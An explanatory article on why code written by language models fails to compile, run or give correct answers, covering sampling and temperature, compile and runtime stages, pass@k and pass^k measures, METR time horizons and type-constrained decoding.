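# Why code written by language models fails to compile or run, and how its reliability is measured

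## How a language model writes a program, and the points at which it can fail

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing, including a great deal of source code, so it can continue a request such as "write a program that averages the numbers in this file" with the program itself. Programmers now get a growing share of their software this way. Some of that code works at once. Some of it does not compile, meaning that the compiler cannot translate it into a form the computer can run. Some crashes, some will not install on another machine, and some runs without errors but prints the wrong answer. Researchers count these failures in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare without knowing how a model produces code, which stages a program must pass to count as correct, and whether the model could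 try the code out.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text, one or more characters long, from a fixed list called its vocabulary. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that produces a program. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the request and the program so far. The software around the model then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the program, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the software draws a special end token. Nothing in the loop checks the program against the rules of the programming language. Those rules affect the output only through the probabilities, which the model learned from code that mostly followed them.

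The tokens do not line up with the units of the programming language either. A compiler always splits `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, with or without spaces. A model's tokens are based on how frequently strings occur, so adding a space can change them. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example in which a model received `.factorial` as the two tokens `.factor` and `ial`, and translated the program incorrectly into another language. Adding a space after the dot, which does not affect what the program does, changed the tokens to `.` and ` factorial`, and the model then translated the program correctly. Across many such rewrites, the best of the nine models tested switched between a correct and an incorrect answer in about 6% of the cases where the tokens had changed. Average accuracy changed much less, because switches in the two directions partly cancel out.

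Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one. According to *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), it typically runs from 0 to 1, and higher values give more varied output. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives the right variable name a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. At temperature 1, the wrong name comes up one time in ten. At 0.5 it comes up about one time in eighty, and at 2 one time in four. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the wrong name never comes up in this example, but it would come up every time if the model gave it the higher probability.

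The same prompt can give different programs, and one different token early on is enough, since every later prediction depends on it. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that setting the temperature to 0, which should remove this variation, only reduced it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the cause. The company's researchers sent one model the same request, about the physicist Richard Feynman rather than code, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

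Rounding causes these differences. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. On a busy server, that order depends on how many users' requests the machine is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. When the researchers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test this change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

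Users often cannot set the temperature. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's models through a GitHub Copilot subscription, where the provider controls the temperature and does not expose it.

A generated program is one of many that the model could have written, so careful studies repeat each task. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked 15 models to write code for finite element analysis, which engineers use to compute stresses and vibrations by dividing a structure into small pieces. Each model tried each task five times. On one hard task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code twice and incorrect code three times from the same prompt.

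### The stages a program must pass

The Python program below reads numbers from a file, one per line, and prints their average. Its first line loads `rich`, an outside package that formats printed output.

```python
from rich import print

total = 0
count = 0
for line in open("numbers.txt"):
    total = total + float(line)
    count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

The compiler or interpreter first parses the text, which means working out its structure, such as where a loop begins and which lines belong to it. If a closing bracket is missing, the text has no valid structure, so none of the program runs.

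Name resolution matches each name to something the program has defined. If the last line has `totl` instead of `total`, the syntax is still valid, but `totl` refers to nothing.

Type checking looks for type errors, in which a value of one kind is used where the language's rules require another. A line from a file is text, even when it consists of digits, and `float` converts it to a number. Without `float`, the program would try to add text to a number. A fault at any of these points is a compilation error if a compiler or type checker rejects the program for it before the program runs.

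The program also needs its packages. On a machine without `rich` it stops, even if the code is correct, and its author may never notice because they have `rich` installed. The order here is a little artificial, since build tools normally fetch packages before the compiler checks names and types. A compiler can't check calls into a package it doesn't have.

Then the program has to run without crashing. If `numbers.txt` is empty, `count` is still 0 when the last line divides by it, and the program crashes. This is a runtime error, and it depends on the data, so the same program may have worked on every earlier file.

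Now suppose the last line divides by `count - 1`, which belongs in the formula for sample variance. For a file with 2, 4 and 6, the program prints 6 instead of 4, and no tool reports an error. A test can catch the mistake. It is a short piece of code that runs the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. But the input has to be one for which the faulty program prints a wrong answer. A file of three zeros would miss the mistake, because the correct average is 0 and the faulty program also prints 0.

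If no test catches the wrong divisor, the error remains at the last stage, where what matters is whether the program does what the person wanted. Code that compiles, runs and looks finished but does the wrong thing is a silent failure. Researchers call a program functionally correct if it does what was asked, and in practice they judge this by whether it passes a set of tests.

A single token can determine the stage at which a program fails. Mündler and colleagues give an example in TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with type checking), a partial program that ends with `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. If the next token is a semicolon, the program fails to parse. If it is `ber`, the name becomes `number`, which the program hasn't declared. The continuation `, 10)` avoids both errors but fails type checking, and CodeLlama 34B, an older open model, wrote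 this one. The continuation `.toString()` is valid because it converts the number to text first.

### Compiled and interpreted languages

In a compiled language such as Rust or Java, a compiler translates the whole program before any of it runs, and checks names and types on the way. In an interpreted language such as Python, an interpreter carries out the program step by step, and finds a bad name or a mismatched type only when it gets there. (Python does parse the whole file first, so the missing bracket stops it at once.) The same six defects therefore surface at different moments:

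| Defect | In Rust | In Python |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Compilation error | Syntax error before the first line runs |
| Undeclared name `totl` | Compilation error | Runtime error at the last line, after the loop |
| Text added to a number | Compilation error | Runtime error inside the loop; no type error if the file is empty |
| Package not installed | The build stops | Runtime error at the first line |
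| Empty file | Crash with whole numbers; prints "NaN" with decimals | Runtime error at the division |
| Divisor `count - 1` | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

For the second row, the Rust compiler gives an "unresolved name" error, which the Rust documentation's *Error code E0425* covers. For the third, the Rust documentation's *Error code E0308* describes the error for passing text to a function that takes a whole number. The compiler marks the location and names both the type it expected and the type it found. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* lists the same two mistakes, along with division by zero, as exceptions, which are errors that occur while a program runs. The Rust compiler cannot catch the empty file in advance because it does not read the data. According to the Rust documentation's *Operator expressions*, dividing a whole number by zero makes the program "panic",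 Rust's word for this kind of crash.

In Python, a mistake can also go unnoticed if the line containing it never runs. Real Python's *The Ultimate Guide to Python Type Checking* gives a two-line example that would add the number 1 to the word "two", but only under a condition that is never true, so Python runs it without reporting an error. In real software, the line that never runs is often the one that handles some rare fault, and an undeclared name can remain there undetected for a long time.

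Programmers can find some errors in Python code before it runs by using a separate checker such as mypy. The mypy documentation shows it catching an attempt to add 1 to text that a user has typed in. Mypy works best when the code has type hints, which are notes on what kind of value each variable holds. Python does not enforce these hints, according to the *typing* page of its documentation, so a generated program can contradict its own type hints and still run.

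This affects what researchers can count. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) left interpreted languages out of their study of faulty generated code because the same mistake, such as an undeclared variable, would be a compilation error in one language and a runtime error in another. Even among compiled languages, the totals depend on the compiler, so a higher count may not mean more mistakes. When the same models attempted the same problems, 23,416 programs failed to compile in Rust and 6,996 in Java. Nogueira and colleagues point to Rust's stricter checks to explain the difference.

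### Test-based benchmarks

Many published figures on generated code come from test-based benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks, each with its own tests that the model normally does not see. Researchers run the generated code against the tests and usually count it as correct only if it passes all of them. HumanEval and MBPP, two older, widely used benchmarks, consist of short, self-contained programs. SWE-bench starts from an existing software project and a problem that needs fixing. *LoopArena* (2026) describes success on SWE-bench as leaving the project's files in a correct state.

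A pass-or-fail score does not show the stage at which a program failed. The missing bracket and the wrong divisor both score zero, and Nogueira and colleagues object that such results give no idea of what went wrong. Some benchmarks record more detail. García-Carrasco and colleagues had models write control software for small simulated devices and sorted the results into four groups: passes; programs that failed to build or failed the first round of tests; programs that passed that round but misbehaved when connected to the simulated device; and runs that ended with nothing submitted.

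The benchmark's easiest task shows how the choice of tests can determine whether a faulty program passes. The program must switch a pump on when the level in a tank drops below 30, switch it off when the level rises above 80, and leave it as it was in between. A program can pass the obvious tests, which check the two thresholds, and still get the middle range wrong. The hidden tests cover that range. The benchmark's rule lets them check only what the task description states, so a model cannot fail for missing an unstated requirement.

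### A single answer and a coding agent

In the simplest experiments, the model writes its program in one go and cannot compile any of it to check for errors. The researchers then compile and test the result.

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can read files, edit them, run commands and see the results. If it leaves out a bracket, it gets an error message moments later and can put the bracket back. It can fix the undeclared name, the text in place of a number and the missing package in the same way. But it sees the crash on an empty file only if it runs the program on an empty file, and the wrong divisor produces no error message. Agents' remaining mistakes therefore probably lie mostly in the later stages.

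Hamdi and colleagues tested six models on the same 17 tasks, both with single answers and as agents. With a minimal agent program that allowed only two actions, running Python code and submitting an answer, the share of correct programs from DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 32.9% to 65.9%. In OpenHands, a fuller system with a terminal, a file editor and a web browser, the same model reached only 44.7%. Some results got worse. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single answers but in none of its five OpenHands runs, because every run used up its token allowance before submitting anything. An agent can run out of budget in the middle of a repair, which can't happen with a single answer, and 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs ended at a token or time limit. The minimal agent could submit only if its most recent run of code had finished without an error, yet 146 of its 510 attempts ended in a submission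 that failed the benchmark's checks.

Many apparent contradictions in the evidence arise because some studies let models use tools to run their code and others don't. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models are "still far from being suitable for reliable standalone code generation", while García-Carrasco and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-5.4, working as an agent, produced correct device software in 14 of 15 runs. Nogueira and colleagues studied errors in code that models wrote without tools, with at most two retries after test feedback in part of the data, and they limit their conclusion to those conditions. The gpt-5.4 agent could build, run and repair its code for up to an hour before submitting it. Nogueira and colleagues also used older and mostly smaller models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, so tools can't account for the whole difference in results. Hamdi and colleagues make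 a cleaner comparison by holding the models and tasks fixed. They found that running the code doubled the success rate at best and lowered it on some tasks.

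## How failures are turned into pass rates and reliability figures

Hamdi and colleagues reported that 65.9% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's attempts passed every check. The same attempts would give other percentages if the researchers counted the programs that ran, the individual checks passed, or the tasks solved at least once in five tries. Some of these figures can be close to 100% even for a model that fails often.

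### Six figures from ten attempts

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for a Rust program that averages a file of numbers, and prepares ten tests for it. One attempt does not compile. Two compile but mishandle an empty file, so each passes nine of the ten tests. The other seven pass all ten.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error rate | How often does the compiler reject the output? | 10% |
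| compile@3 | How likely is it that at least one of three attempts compiles? | 1.00 |
| Share of tests passed | What fraction of all the tests does the code pass? | 88% |
| Strict task success, or pass@1 | How often does a single attempt pass every test? | 70% |
| pass@3 | How likely is it that at least one of three attempts passes every test? | 0.992 |
| pass^3 | How likely is it that all three attempts pass every test? | 0.292 |

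The compiler error rate counts programs, so a program with one missing semicolon counts the same as one with forty type errors. It also does not measure whether the programs that compile work correctly. Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026), in *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, had agents write Java web applications for eight business cases in three set-ups. All 24 applications compiled, but only 11 passed all their tests. The perfect compile rate is not very surprising, because the agents could run the compiler as they worked.

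Strict task success gives no credit for a program that passes nine tests out of ten. Researchers usually call this measure the resolve rate when they test agents that change an existing project. The share of tests passed gives partial credit. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) explains that this share was reported for APPS, an earlier benchmark, only because strict scores were so low that a less noisy number was needed.

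Both measures depend on the tests. If the researcher in the example had left out the empty-file test, strict success would be 90% instead of 70% for the same programs. HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues introduced, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem to catch wrong programs that pass the original tests.

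### At least one success in k attempts

An early way to measure pass@k was to generate exactly k programs for each task and check whether any of them passed. Each task then gives a single yes or no, which can easily change on the next trial. Chen and colleagues, who were presenting Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, generated n = 200 programs per task instead. They counted the c programs that passed and computed

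pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of choices that contain no success. In the example, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts out of ten, and only one of them consists of the three failures. So pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or about 0.992. Researchers compute this value for each task in a benchmark and average the results.

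The formula works because any three attempts chosen without regard to their results are as good a test as three new ones. Averaging over all 120 possible sets of three removes much of the noise from the estimate.

With an observed success rate of 0.7, a simple shortcut estimates pass@3 as 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, and with few attempts its estimates can be well below the true value on average. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher makes only two attempts. The shortcut gives 0 if both fail (a quarter of the time), 0.75 if one succeeds (half the time) and 1 if both succeed (a quarter of the time), which is 0.625 on average. Their formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same cases, which is 0.75 on average. The bias shrinks with more attempts. For 50 successes in 200 attempts, an example from *The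 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the shortcut gives a pass@10 of 0.944 and the formula gives 0.948.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which of the k programs is right. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as picking the best of k programs with an "oracle" that knows the tests. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, and the tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers chose without the tests, taking the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain disappeared.

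The best temperature depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. The pass@1 and pass@100 figures in a paper may therefore have been measured at different temperatures.

### Success in all k attempts

Somebody who lets an agent change software unattended usually gets one attempt per task and needs it to work, every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. The reasoning behind its formula is the same, except that C(c, k) counts the choices that contain only successes:

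pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With seven successes, there are 35 ways to choose three of them, so the pass^3 estimate is 35/120, or 0.292. Calamo and colleagues use a simpler formula, (c/n)^k, which gives 0.343. When there are few attempts, this formula gives estimates that are too high on average. In the two-attempt case above, the true pass^2 is 0.25, but the simpler formula averages 0.375.

As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. On one HumanEval problem, a single program from Codex had a 0.9 probability of passing, so ten attempts would all pass only about 35% of the time. On a much harder problem, the probability was 0.005, but 100 attempts would include at least one pass about 39% of the time.

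Two models with the same pass@1 can behave very differently. A model that always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, as does a model that solves each task on half of its attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Model B has a 0.5 chance of success on each attempt, so three attempts all fail with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, and all succeed with the same probability. Model A gives the same result every time, so its users gain nothing from trying again, but they can learn which tasks to give it. Trying again does help Model B's users if their tests are good enough to recognise a success, but a success doesn't make the next attempt any more likely to work.

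Real models fall in between. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its pass@1 would be 0.5, its pass@3 about 0.63 and its pass^3 about 0.38.

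### When tests stand in for attempts

The pass@k formula assumes that n counts independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse in which n is the number of unit tests, which check small parts of a program, run on a single attempt. Suppose the one program passes 4 of 10 tests. Of the 252 ways to choose five tests, six contain only failed ones, so the formula gives a "pass@5" of 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. This is the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passed, but the program is wrong and no other attempt exists. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests, also 40%, gets 1.000.

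Jiang and colleagues write that current benchmarks make this mistake, but the implementation they analyze is from their own benchmark, CodeBench. Their main results come from a simulation in which three invented agents each made eight attempts at ten tasks. The misused formula gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0 to 0.125. A random-number generator produced the attempts, so the size of the gap reflects the simulation's settings, though the arithmetic is wrong for real agents too. Their name for the corrected measure, "reliability@k", can also mislead, because the measure is pass@k with the right n and still requires only one success in k attempts.

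The paper's only test on a real repository had five tasks, all from the astronomy library astropy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one attempt at each and could edit files but not run code. Its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it resolved only one task. Most of these tests check that existing features still work. On one task, the agent's change passed all 644 of those tests and failed both tests for the behaviour it was supposed to fix. By the paper's test counts, an agent that submitted no change would have passed about 93% of the tests on average while resolving no tasks. Five tasks are too few to judge Claude Code, but they show that doing nothing can score higher on the share of tests passed than attempting a fix.

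In a case outside CodeBench, Calamo and colleagues' first set-up had agents write each of eight applications once, and five passed all their tests. They report a pass@3 of 98.2%, which they describe as the chance that at least one of three attempts at the same project passes. But they calculated it using n = 8 attempts and c = 5 passes, which treats eight different projects as eight attempts at one project. One attempt per project is only enough to calculate pass@1, which is 62.5% here. They also report a version that counts each test as an attempt, which gives the second set-up a pass@5 of 99.5% when 66% of its tests passed.

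The first set-up also shows that partial credit and strict success can differ widely even without misuse. The applications passed 821 of 825 tests, or 99.5%, but the four failures were spread across three applications, so more than a third of the applications failed under strict scoring.

### Success rates by length of task

A pass rate means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert, and defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds with a chosen probability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent takes, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

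To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled engineers to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Its suite had 228 tasks before the latest update, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, usually with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks there were no valid timings, and METR used an expert's value instead. METR then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve:

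log(p / (1−p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR fits α and β to each model's results. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left-hand side by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t where p is 0.5, and the same curve gives a shorter horizon for 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's evaluation put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% would give about half a minute, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants to leave code unreviewed needs a success rate of at least 99%, so the published horizons do not directly show how long a task they could give the model.

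METR's original plot showed the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports weaker results on the open-ended work that the update also includes. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

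Horizons near the top of the range are very uncertain, because few tasks are that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older tasks was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A research note by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times might also lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The same errors probably make the 80% horizons too low.

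The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with several treatments of the human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times were off by as much as people's times differ from one another.

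Nguyen and Fithian question the curve's shape. In METR's data, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons in the flat part of the curve, like GPT-5's 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, are also hard to determine, because a small change in the success rate changes them a lot.

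METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, unlike much everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models by extrapolation from benchmarks. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI capabilities, and METR never measured it, so the ratio of more than 100 between the benchmark and workplace figures deserves little weight. The short horizons on real work are harder to dismiss, and Newsroom America likewise reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. These short horizons may partly reflect the requests, since no model can reach 80% at any length if more than a fifth of requests are impossible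 or too vague to satisfy.

### Sampling error and rare failures

One attempt at a task gives a 0 or a 1, whatever the underlying success rate. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise but cannot show where it comes from. Suppose Models A and B each make one attempt at 100 tasks, and both score about 50. If the researcher repeats the benchmark, Model A scores the same again, while Model B's score varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, so 45 and 55 are ordinary results. Five attempts per task would cut that standard deviation to about 2.2 points and reveal the difference between the models. The 100 tasks may also be atypical, and only adding more tasks reduces that source of error.

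Many studies still generate only one program per problem. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* does this at temperature 0, which should make the output repeatable but, as the Thinking Machines test showed, does not always do so on a shared server. Even when the output is repeatable, it is only one of the programs the model might write if the request were worded slightly differently.

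Small samples leave a wide range of possible success rates. One success in five, as in Jiang and colleagues' pilot, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%. The 14 correct runs out of 15 that García-Carrasco and colleagues reported for gpt-5.4 give an interval of 68% to 99.8%. These intervals assume independent runs, but repeated runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real ranges are probably wider. Nguyen and Fithian include a correlation between runs in their model for this reason.

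Rare failures matter most when people use a lot of generated code. If 1% of an agent's changes are faulty and a company accepts 1,000 of them without review, it should expect about ten faulty changes. If failures are unrelated, the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000, and a project that needs 20 changes has an 82% chance that all of them are correct. At a 5% failure rate, that chance falls to 36%. Related failures don't change the average of ten, but they may occur in clusters, for example when an agent repeats one wrong assumption across many files.

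Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Solving all 164 HumanEval problems would show only that the rate is probably below 2% on similar problems.

### Consistency, robustness and calibration

Researchers also use "reliability" for properties that no single pass rate measures. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and treated reliability, robustness and consistency as one group of outcomes, alongside correctness and security. It found that benchmarks and evaluation practices are not yet standardised.

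Consistency means getting the same result from the same request, whether or not that result is a success. Model A, for example, is perfectly consistent on the tasks it always fails. A high pass^k requires both consistency and success.

Robustness means that changes that should not matter do not affect the result. Li, Deng and Nie tested this with extra spaces in code. Jiang and colleagues tested it by running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, under two different agent names in its instructions. With eight attempts at each of ten tasks, pass@5 was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. They suspect the names caused the gap, but the sample is small, and a few tasks could account for it.

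Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its success rate, so about nine in ten of the programs it rates 90% likely to work do work. The Codex experiment suggests that token probabilities partly indicate whether a program will work, since choosing programs by them raised the success rate from 37.7% to 44.5%. Calibration affects how much code people have to check. Suppose that ten of 1,000 changes are faulty. If an agent flags 50 changes as doubtful and eight of the faulty ones are among them, a reviewer who reads only those 50 leaves two faults. If the flags are unrelated to the faults, reviewing 50 changes leaves nine or ten.

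## Why predicting the next token produces code that does not type-check

One wrong token can make a compiler reject a whole program, and the sampling loop has no step that would block such a token. If each token of a 300-token program had a 0.1% chance of breaking it, independently of the others, about 26% of such programs would fail to compile.

### Why sampling gives no guarantee

In the formal argument, a programming language is a set of strings, L, that contains every text the compiler accepts. A model's vocabulary includes all the common single characters, so its tokens can spell out any program, and also any text that is not a program. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

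p(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Language models normally give every token a probability above zero. Sampling can therefore generate any string, with no prior guarantee that the result is in L (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Compilation*). Many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some texts but keeps likely tokens that break the program. Temperature 0 leaves a single text, which may also be outside L.

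This argument shows only that errors are possible. A model that had learned the rules very well could put nearly all its probability on valid programs, so experiments have to show how common the errors are and what causes them.

### Grammar and types in an unfinished program

To keep a model inside L, software would have to judge programs before they are finished. The relevant set is the prefix language, which contains every text that some continuation turns into a valid program:

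prefix(L) = { s : there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

A half-written function counts as valid if some way of finishing it would compile. Complete programs that compile also count, because nothing needs to be added to them. An ordinary compiler cannot test whether a half-written function could be finished into code that compiles, because it rejects the function for being incomplete.

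Syntax is fairly easy to check. Most of a language's syntax follows a context-free grammar, in which the rules for building a construct, such as a loop or a bracketed expression, are the same wherever it appears. A parser can keep a stack of the constructs that are still open. For example, a square bracket opened inside a round one must close first, and the parser can check this by looking only at the top of the stack.

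Types depend on context that may be far away. Whether a program may pass `num` to a function depends on the declaration of `num`, which could be 200 lines up or in another file. A stack doesn't work here, because a program can use its variables in any order and any number of times. The checker needs a table of every name in scope and its type.

Unfinished expressions are even harder to check. If `num` is a number, `parseInt(num` looks like an error because `parseInt` expects text, but continuing with `.toString()` would make the code valid. Before rejecting the code, a checker therefore has to work out whether any series of further operations leads from a number to text. This is a version of what logicians call type inhabitation, the problem of determining whether any expression of a given type exists. *AGDecode* (2026) describes the same difficulty for other properties of programs, where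 checking a prefix means reasoning about every continuation that the software would permit.

A language model does not run such a search. According to Mündler and colleagues, it may fail to learn complex rules, and random sampling can produce code that breaks even a rule it has learned.

### Other causes

The software never revises a token after adding it to the program. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) and *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) both attribute the build-up of errors to this, since everything after a mistake has to continue from it. Some parts of a program also depend on code that comes later. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) gives the example of import lines, which go at the top of a file although the code below determines which ones are needed.

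Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, tested a system that can delete code the model has already written. After each line, the system patches the unfinished program so that it can run, checks its syntax and runs the task's visible tests. If a check fails, the system deletes everything from the faulty line onwards and the model continues from there. After two failures in a row at the same place, the system goes back to the statement the model was least certain about. Across seven models, this worked better than starting again with the same token budget, by up to 26 percentage points of pass@1. This is fairly good evidence that being unable to revise earlier tokens does harm, but 26 points is the largest gain, not a typical one, and some of the improvement may come from the test results the system gets after each line.

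An agent can edit its file afterwards, so this cause probably matters most for single answers.

The evidence that scarce training data causes compile errors is weaker and older. In early 2025, Mündler and colleagues cited tests on difficult problems, published under the name Gusanidas, in which 18% of Rust programs from OpenAI's o1-mini failed to compile, as did 27% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% of those from DeepSeek R1. For OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data, the rates were 40% to 60% for every model. These models are long out of date, and the higher rates could also be explained by the two languages' strict type systems, which reject mistakes that other languages let through. One of Mündler and colleagues' own cases shows how a pattern from a common language can cause an error in another. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was translating a Python program into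 TypeScript and called `split` with no argument, which Python allows and TypeScript does not.

Libraries also change after a model's training data ends, so a call that was correct in the old version may no longer compile. This almost certainly causes some errors, but its share of all errors is unclear. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave seven models tasks that required recently changed Rust libraries. An average of 70% of the programs written without compiler feedback failed to compile, but so did 62% on a different task, translating C code into Rust.

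Models can also fail because they have not seen the code they need to use. *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context* (Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues, 2023) reported that models worked well when the surrounding code gave enough context, but not when they needed types or functions from elsewhere in the project or from a library. This finding may apply much less to today's agents, which can open and read those files.

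### How type-constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds the missing check during generation by blocking every next token that would make a valid program impossible. Earlier systems mostly enforced syntax, but Mündler and colleagues built one that also enforces types for a large part of TypeScript.

Their `parseInt` example comes from a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. The partial program ends like this:

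```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which fails type checking because `num` is a number. With them, the loop runs as follows:

1. The software draws a token as usual, in this case the comma.
2. A checker tests whether the program with that token added is still in the prefix language. If it is, the token stays and the loop moves on.
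3. If it is not, the software sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the rest and draws again. The model does not have to run a second time.
4. The software accepts the end token only when the program is complete and valid.

The loop can't get stuck at step 3. The program so far is in the prefix language, so it has at least one valid continuation, and the vocabulary contains that continuation's first character. Every step keeps the program in the prefix language, so any program that reaches the end token is valid.

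The checker is a prefix automaton. An automaton reads a text one character at a time and moves between states as it reads. Here, a state records which construct the program is in the middle of, the names declared so far and their types, and the type the context requires. After `parseInt(num`, the state records that the argument is so far a number but must end up as text. Every state a *prefix* automaton can reach has a path to a complete, valid program, so a partial program can be finished if the automaton is still in some state after reading it. A comma after `num` would end the argument while it is still a number, so the automaton would have no state to move to.

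To rule out dead ends, the automaton uses a type search to check in advance whether a number can still become text. The search treats types as nodes in a graph and operations as directed edges between them. From "number", the member `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". Because this path exists, the automaton permits `.toString`. CodeLlama 34B gave it a high probability among the remaining continuations, and the finished program compiled.

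There are infinitely many types, because a function can return a function that returns a function, and so on. The search therefore avoids revisiting types and skips most types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal type. Skipping types blocks some valid programs but never lets an invalid one through.

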